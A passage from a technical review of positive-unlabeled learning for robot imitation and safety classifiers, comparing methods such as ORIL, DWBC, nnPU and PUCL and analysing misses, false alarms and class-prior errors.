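| Walker walk | 829 | 836 | 396 | 248 |

ORIL got slightly better on two tasks and worse on two, and stayed ahead of cloning on all four. Setting η far too high is evidently not always harmful. This fits the theory for the logistic loss, under which the unbiased estimate can fall without limit while the classifier still ranks successes above failures. The 27% drop on humanoid running suggests that this robustness has limits, although the extra episodes may also have hurt the policy directly.

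Surprisingly, ORIL performed about as well when a tenth of the best episodes served as demonstrations as when a quarter or all of them did. When all of them are demonstrations, none are left in the buffer, so every unlabeled episode is a failure by this definition and PN labels would be correct.

These results don't show that a handful of demonstrations is enough for a robot laboratory. The tasks use a few joint angles and velocities instead of images, so there are far fewer irrelevant details to memorize. They also reward partial progress, so a policy can do well with an imprecise reward.

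### Discriminator outputs as cloning weights

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, do without a reward. Their method, DWBC, is a form of behavioral cloning that copies some recorded actions more strongly than others. A discriminator d, trained with the unbiased estimator and η = 0.5, sets the weights:

- expert actions: α − η / (d · (1 − d))
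- unlabeled actions: 1 / (1 − d)

The experiments use α = 7.5 and clip d to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. An unlabeled action then has a weight of 10 when d = 0.9 and 1.1 when d = 0.1. The discriminator also receives the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. As the policy improves, this probability helps the discriminator identify expert actions among the unlabeled ones.

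In one group of tests, Xu, Zhan and colleagues took ten expert trajectories, mixed some of them with 1,000 random ones and used the remaining expert trajectories as demonstrations. The table shows results for two simulated bodies, a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah", on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. The expert shares are calculated from the sizes of the data sets.

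| Body | Demonstrations | Expert share of unlabeled data | Cloning of demonstrations | ORIL | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 | 12% | 75 | 71 | 87 |
| Hopper | 4 | 22% | 76 | 8 | 87 |
| Hopper | 1 | 29% | 24 | 60 | 87 |
| Half-cheetah | 7 | 0.3% | 25 | 10 | 44 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 0.6% | 6 | 4 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | 0.9% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On the hopper, DWBC did as well with one demonstration as with seven, because the unlabeled data contained plenty of expert behavior. The half-cheetah data are closer to the robot laboratory's situation, with about a million unlabeled states and very few successes early in training. On these data, DWBC's score fell from 44 to 3 when the number of demonstrations dropped from seven to one, even though the unlabeled data then contained three times as many expert trajectories.

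ORIL and DWBC use the same estimator with the same η, so the large differences between their scores must have other causes. Xu, Zhan and colleagues attribute ORIL's poor results to the difficulty of offline reinforcement learning on low-quality data. They found no public code for ORIL, so they reimplemented it, and their version may differ from the original.

DWBC had the best score on 27 of the 36 data sets, which had between 1 and 70 demonstrations. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it does not show how much PU learning contributes, because the comparison has no version of DWBC with a PN discriminator or with nnPU. ORIL's experiments include PN versions but none with nnPU, so neither paper shows whether the non-negative correction would have improved its results.

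### Why the unbiased classifiers did not collapse

The theory predicts that a large network trained with the unbiased estimator and the logistic loss will memorize the demonstrations. ORIL and DWBC both use this estimator and loss, but their results suggest that neither collapsed completely. Several features of their training may have helped prevent this.

ORIL augments its training images because a reward model could otherwise reach a perfect score by memorizing the expert states. The network sees a different crop and coloring of a frame each time, so it cannot simply store the frame. The PN version also used augmentation, so augmentation does not explain the advantage of PU learning, but it may well have made the unbiased estimator usable. It cannot explain the results on the control tasks, which have no images.

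ORIL trains its reward model on only half of the unlabeled rollouts, while the policy learns from all of them. This prevents the model from individually lowering the score of every successful rollout. It gives less protection against memorizing the demonstrations, because a network that accepts only those demonstrations will reject successful rollouts in both halves.

DWBC trains its policy for 500,000 steps but updates the discriminator only once every 100 steps, or 5,000 times in total, which works much like early stopping. ORIL's reward model trained for a million steps, so it had no such protection. ORIL's reported returns are averages over the second half of training, so a late collapse would have lowered them.

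ORIL's policy copies a stored action if a second network, the critic, predicts more total reward for it than for the policy's own choice. The policy uses only the order of these predictions, so multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which actions it copies. ORIL can therefore still learn when the reward model gives all rollouts low scores, as long as successes score slightly higher and the critic can detect the small differences.

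Xu, Zhan and colleagues clip the discriminator's output d because the weights 1/d and 1/(1 − d) grow without limit as d approaches 0 and 1, respectively. They do not specify in their appendix whether the discriminator's own loss also uses the clipped values, which matters for memorization.

If clipping also applies to the outputs used in the training loss, the logistic loss becomes bounded. At η = 0.5, the lowest possible risk estimate is then −0.99, and a demonstration whose output has passed 0.9 no longer affects training. The network can still memorize the demonstrations until their outputs reach 0.9. If clipping applies only to the cloning weights, the risk estimate can fall without limit, and clipping only limits the damage to the policy.

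If the discriminator collapsed, its clipped outputs would be 0.9 for every demonstration and 0.1 for every unlabeled action. The weights would be 1.9 and 1.1, so DWBC would copy random behavior more than half as strongly as the demonstrations. The discriminator probably did not collapse, because DWBC beat cloning the demonstrations alone on all 12 data sets that mixed expert and random trajectories.

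A second test by Xu, Zhan and colleagues supports this conclusion. They used the discriminator to compare nine trained policies in each of three environments. For each policy, they ran the discriminator on the expert data with that policy's action probabilities as input, then averaged its output. These averages ranked almost every pair of policies correctly. A discriminator that had only memorized the expert data would have given all nine policies nearly the same high value.

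None of the experiments removes these features one at a time, so each feature's contribution is unknown. Together, the experiments show that an unbiased estimator can work well with enough regularization, but not that regularization makes the non-negative correction unnecessary, since PURL also had augmentation and dropout and still did worse than nn-PURL on lifting.

### Changing the expert data

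*Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) describes discriminator-based methods such as ORIL and DWBC as prone to overfitting, especially when expert data are very limited. To address the shortage of expert data, its method, OILCA, trains a generative model to estimate what the expert would have done in a different state and adds the results to the expert set. OILCA clearly beat its baselines both on familiar control tasks and in environments that differed from the training data.

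Generated examples increase n_p, the quantity that most limits accuracy in the theory. But they all derive from the same few demonstrations, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand new recordings. If the generative model misrepresents the expert's behavior, the expert set is also no longer a sample of real successes, and the subtraction in both estimators becomes biased.

Demonstrations can vary in quality, with an unknown share of them optimal. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) therefore treats them as the unlabeled set. During training, its algorithm repeatedly selects the demonstrations that best match the current policy's trajectories. As the policy improves, the selection should shift from poor demonstrations to good ones.

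This exchange of roles increases the error when demonstrations are scarce. In the error rate η/√n_p + 1/√n_u, the unlabeled set has a weight of 1 and the positive set has a weight of η. At η = 0.5, using 50 independent demonstrations as the unlabeled set instead of the positive set doubles their part of the error, from 0.071 to 0.141. A laboratory that is confident in its 50 demonstrations should keep them as positives.

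## Safety classifiers and the cost of each kind of error

A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss accepts an unsafe state, and a false alarm rejects a safe one. If a robot arm works next to a glass, a miss may let the arm break the glass, while a false alarm forces the arm to take a detour or keeps it from finishing its task. The kind of error an estimator tends to produce depends on whether the labeled positives are safe states or failures.

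### Safe demonstrations as positives

Suppose the positives come from safe demonstrations and 100 of every 1,000 rollout states are unsafe, so η = 0.9. A network that memorizes the demonstrations under the unbiased estimator rejects almost everything the demonstrator did not do. It misses few hazards, but it may leave the policy with no permitted way to do the task.

Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, measured how often a network rejected positives and accepted negatives on handwritten digits and photographs. Under the unbiased estimator, the network rejected more positives and accepted fewer negatives as training went on. The non-negative estimator stopped the rise in rejected positives but accepted more negatives. Its total error was lower only because it rejected so many fewer positives. For a safety classifier whose labeled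 positives are safe demonstrations, the same pattern would mean far fewer false alarms but more misses.

Li and colleagues attribute nnPU's unequal error rates to its negative-class term approaching zero. Their estimator, DC-PU, uses the positive-class risk instead of zero as the lower limit for that term, and adds a constraint that brings the two risks closer together. They report higher accuracy and more stable training. But a laboratory that considers misses much worse than false alarms has no reason to want the two risks to be equal.

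If the class prior is set slightly too high, nnPU can fail to penalize a classifier for accepting many unsafe states. For example, if the code assumes η' = 0.95 when the true prior is 0.9, a classifier can accept all 900 safe states and 50 of the 100 unsafe ones, and its estimated risk under the zero-one loss is still zero, the same as a perfect classifier's.

### Known failures as positives

A laboratory can also label failures and leave everything else unlabeled. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning from negatives and unlabeled data is functionally the same as PU learning, so the same code works with the labels swapped. The class prior is now the share of unsafe states, 0.1 in the example. The consequences of false positives and false negatives also swap, so a false negative now means classifying an unsafe state as safe.

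| Labeled positives | Unbiased estimator, after memorization | Non-negative estimator, prior too high |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations | Rejects safe states | Accepts unsafe states |
| Known failures | Accepts unsafe states | Rejects safe states |

An overfitted unbiased classifier is dangerous rather than just obstructive, because it has memorized the recorded failures and accepts every new one as safe. With nnPU and η' = 0.15, a classifier can reject 50 safe states along with the 100 unsafe ones without increasing its estimated risk. These false alarms affect 5.6% of the safe states, which is much less serious than missing half of the hazards.

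When the positives are failures, a prior that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. With η' = 0.05, a perfect classifier and one that calls every state safe both have an estimated risk of 0.05 under either estimator. Rounding the prior up, which Kiryo and colleagues' tests favored, is therefore the cautious choice here, though it is risky when the positives are safe states.

### Counting errors in 1,000 states

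The table compares two classifiers on the same 1,000 rollout states. The strict one rejects nearly everything and the lenient one accepts too much. The harm from errors is measured in units of one false alarm.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 100 unsafe states | 1 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 900 safe states | 850 | 10 |
| Cost if a miss costs 1 | 851 | 70 |
| Cost if a miss costs 10 | 860 | 610 |
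| Cost if a miss costs 100 | 950 | 6,010 |

The strict classifier is the better choice if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Plain PU risk always weights the two errors equally. Under the zero-one loss, the true risk is 0.851 for the strict classifier and 0.070 for the one that misses 60 hazards, whichever class supplies the positives, so an accurate estimate strongly favors the second classifier.

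Memorization can reverse this ranking. If the strict classifier accepts all of its training demonstrations, its unbiased estimate on the training data is −0.849 and its non-negative estimate is 0. Both are below the lenient classifier's 0.070, but the strict classifier still raises 850 false alarms.

### Class weights and moved thresholds

To make misses count for more, an engineer can put the costs into the risk. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2018), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error*, give an accepted negative the penalty α and a rejected positive the penalty 1 − α. With T again standing for the negative-class term, the weighted estimate is

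(1 − α) · η · L_expert(+1) + α · T.

If missing a failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, α is 10/11 when safe states are the positives and 1/11 when failures are. The best possible classifier is the same in both cases, and accepts a state only if its probability of being safe exceeds about 0.91.

The weights affect the unbiased and non-negative estimators differently. With safe positives and the zero-one loss, memorizing the demonstrations lowers the unbiased estimate to −αη. At η = 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 10/11 lowers that minimum from −0.45 to −0.82, so the weighting increases the gain from memorizing.

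Under nnPU, multiplying T by α doesn't change its sign, so with a tolerance of β = 0 the correction triggers on the same values of T. Adjusting the weights also cannot correct for a wrong prior. With η' = 0.95, the classifier that accepts 50 unsafe states has T = 0, which stays zero under any weight. It is therefore better to check the prior before adjusting the weights.

For linear models, the choice of positives also affects whether the risk is guaranteed to be convex. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama prove that the weighted unbiased risk stays convex with a linear-odd loss if α is at most 0.5. This covers the case where failures are the positives and misses are penalized more heavily, but gives no guarantee when safe states are the positives.

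They also show that unequal costs are equivalent to a different class prior in the population where the classifier will be used. In the example, weighting misses tenfold is like preparing for a population in which 47% of states are safe instead of 90%. The engineer cannot get this effect by replacing 0.9 with 0.47 throughout the estimator, because the subtraction must still match the actual buffer. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Imbalanced Data* (2021) warns against a related mistake, increasing the weight of rare positives while leaving the unlabeled data unchanged. This distorts the distribution the classifier learns from. The paper's corrected weights improved the F1 score, a measure that combines missed positives and false detections.

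In the tests by Zavitsanos and Paliouras, this weighted version of nnPU had almost the same AUC as the ordinary one (0.54 to 0.56 for both), but AUC would not show a benefit from a better threshold.

Moving the threshold after training is simpler, because the laboratory can change how much weight it gives each kind of error without retraining. This works only if the scores rank unsafe states below safe ones. If memorization has pushed the score of every rollout state to −5, no threshold can separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. A threshold of 0.91 also assumes that the outputs are probabilities. Training with the logistic loss produces estimates of probabilities, but training with the sigmoid loss does not, so in that case the engineer has to set the threshold on held-out data.

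### Two-step constraint learning

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, by Peng and Billard, uses neither risk estimator. They argue that methods that use them need the demonstrations and the policy to visit safe states in similar proportions, which is often unrealistic. Their two-step method, PUCL, needs only a clean separation between safe and unsafe states, which they can assume because they study constraints that a state either satisfies or violates.

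PUCL requires a known task reward and repeats the following steps:

1. Train the policy under the current constraint, and keep its trajectories that earn clearly more than the demonstration from the same starting point. These have probably broken a rule that the demonstrator obeyed.
2. Measure how far each state in these trajectories is from the nearest demonstrated states. Label the states beyond a chosen distance as reliably unsafe.
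3. From each trajectory, also add the state closest to the unsafe set, because it probably lies near the true boundary.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and the unsafe states, including those saved from earlier rounds.

The four simulated tasks were reaching around obstacles in two dimensions (4 demonstrations), reaching around them in three dimensions (10), obeying hidden speed limits (30), and controlling a running cheetah that must not enter a blocked region (30). On the speed-limit task, the learned policy broke the true constraint in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for maximum-entropy constraint learning (MECL), an established method.

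In the three-dimensional task, PUCL detected 94% of the unsafe region, but only 48% of the region it rejected was unsafe. The policy violated the constraint in 0.47% of steps. Most of PUCL's errors were therefore false alarms, which did little harm there because the arm could still reach its goal by another path. In a narrow workspace, the same classifier might block every path.

PUCL does not need a class prior, but its distance threshold plays a similar role. With a small threshold, PUCL labels nearly everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe, and with a large one it misses hazards close to them. For the cheetah, Peng and Billard chose the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states from an unconstrained policy were reliably unsafe.

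The experiments compared PUCL with MECL, a classifier that labels all policy states unsafe, and a variant of PUCL that finds unsafe states with a density model. They did not include uPU or nnPU. The results support the two-step method over ordinary PN labeling but do not show whether it beats nnPU.

### Memory replay and a moved threshold

In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) rely on the sampling assumption that PUCL avoids. They train an ordinary PN classifier to separate demonstrations from policy states, then lower its threshold, following Elkan and Noto. If a fraction f of safe states is labeled, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.5f. They treat f as adjustable and use thresholds of 0.2 or 0.3. They also keep a memory of the states most likely to be unsafe so that the network doesn't forget hazards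 the policy no longer visits.

The method learned more accurate constraints than MECL, with fewer violations, in two tasks where a point robot moves in a plane. On a third task, where a four-legged robot must avoid a wall, the final gap was small. The comparisons covered only MECL and a version of the method without the memory, so they also leave out uPU and nnPU.

A further test shows how false alarms can hurt a policy. Peng and Billard reran an earlier comparison on the simulated cheetah and found that a PN classifier had learned constraints as accurate as MECL's, although it had seemed worse. But where the policy behaved like the expert, the PN classifier's output settled at 0.5, so the policy kept incurring a cost for safe behavior. Because the training allowed no cost, the penalty weight kept rising, which lowered the reward. With a threshold of 0.2, the penalty weight leveled off and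 the reward eventually matched MECL's.

### A risk predictor trained on violations

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses nnPU with unsafe examples as the positives and a tolerance of zero. Each example pairs a state with a "skill", a code for a sequence of ten actions. A pair is positive if a violation follows within those ten steps, and unlabeled otherwise. Zhang and Guo chose PU learning because violations are rare in their data, and because a decision that causes no immediate violation may still bring the robot close to one.

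To choose a skill, their planner samples 512 candidates, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, samples new candidates around them, and repeats this six times. They tested the method on four simulated robots that must not fall over or hit their heads on the ground. The table shows reward per time step divided by the number of violations, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three runs.

| Robot | Zhang and Guo | Best other method |
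|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 28.68 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 147.00 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Zhang and Guo removed the risk predictor on two robots, and the policy became clearly worse on both. They did not test a uPU or PN version of the predictor, so the benefit may come from predicting risk at all rather than from nnPU.

Two features of the method make false negatives more likely. The unlabeled set excludes every pair that led to a violation, so its hidden positives can only be near misses, which may look different from the labeled violations. The planner also searches for the lowest predicted risk, so it tends to find skills whose risk the network underestimates.

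### Training with known failures

Some laboratories can produce failures on purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses demonstrations in which the agent deliberately violates the constraints, so that the classifier learns where the safe region ends. Such demonstrations are easy to produce in simulation but can be expensive with a physical robot arm.

With safe states as positives, known failures can enter the risk directly. The PNU estimator from *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data* mixes the PN and PU risks. With a mixing weight γ between 0 and 1, it is

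η · L_expert(+1) + γ · (1 − η) · L_failure(−1) + (1 − γ) · T,

where L_failure(−1) is the average loss on the known failures. According to *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026), this estimate varies less than the PN risk, but it is limited to two classes. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) applies the same idea to finding anomalies.

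Hsieh and colleagues' non-negative version replaces the sum of the last two terms with zero when that sum is negative. In the example with η' = 0.95 and γ = 0.5, this reduces the number of hazards that a classifier can accept at no estimated cost from 50 to 33. Replacing only T with zero when it is negative, and leaving the failure term unchanged, would penalize every miss as long as the known failures represent all hazards.

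Known negatives rarely include every kind of negative. For example, a laboratory may have recorded dropped objects but no collisions. Hsieh and colleagues' main method, PUbN, allows for such gaps. It first uses nnPU to estimate how likely each state is to belong to either the positives or the recorded kinds of negatives. It then gives unlabeled states more weight as negatives if they resemble neither. The table gives test errors in percent, and the first error column shows results for nnPU without known negatives.

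| Positives | Known negatives | nnPU or non-negative PNU | PUbN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits | None | 5.76 | 4.64 |
| Even digits | 1, 3 and 5 | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Cats, deer, dogs and horses | None | 23.78 | 21.13 |
| Cats, deer, dogs and horses | Birds and frogs | 22.00 | 18.83 |
| Cats, deer, dogs and horses | Cars and trucks | 22.00 | 20.19 |

PUbN gained more from labeled birds and frogs, which are easy to confuse with the positives, than from labeled vehicles. This suggests that a laboratory should label failures that look almost safe before it labels obvious crashes.

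### Testing for rare hazards

A classifier can have a low estimated risk and still miss rare hazards, even when the estimate is correct. If 1% of rollout states are unsafe, a classifier that accepts every state has a risk of 0.01. The subtraction is also too noisy to detect such hazards. If safe states are the positives and the classifier accepts 98% of them, sampling 50 independent demonstrations gives T a standard deviation of about 0.02, twice the share of unsafe states. nnPU then replaces negative values of T with zero, so an estimate of zero may come from chance, memorization or a wrong prior.

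Other measures that need no labeled negatives have similar limits. Treating unlabeled examples as negatives usually makes a classifier look worse than it is, and *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) corrects for this. But the correction depends on the class prior, and when only 1% of examples are hazardous, even a small error in the prior matters. *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates ranking quality without the prior, but a classifier can rank examples well and still have an unsafe threshold.

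Selecting a network without labeled negatives can also favor a lenient one. On one data set in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, PUbN networks chosen by proxy accuracy accepted 97% of the positives, and 81% of the examples they accepted were truly positive. For networks chosen by accuracy on true labels, the figures were 92% and 88%. If the positives were safe states, choosing by proxy accuracy would let through more hazards.

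A few labeled failures give a much more direct test. The lenient classifier in the table of costs misses 60% of unsafe states, so its chance of catching ten independent failures in a row is about 1 in 10,000. But a classifier that catches all ten could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 26% of such failures. With no misses in 60 failures, that limit falls to 5%, and with none in 300 it falls to 1%. Each failure should come from a separate episode, and none should have been used to train the classifier or set its threshold.

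These limits apply only to the kinds of failure in the test. An operator can look for other kinds by reviewing a random sample of the latest policy's states that the classifier accepted. About 6% of the states the lenient classifier accepts are unsafe, so a review of 50 independent ones would have a 96% chance of finding at least one unsafe state. If only one accepted state in 1,000 were unsafe, that chance would fall to 5%, and deliberately provoking failures would be a better use of the operator's time.
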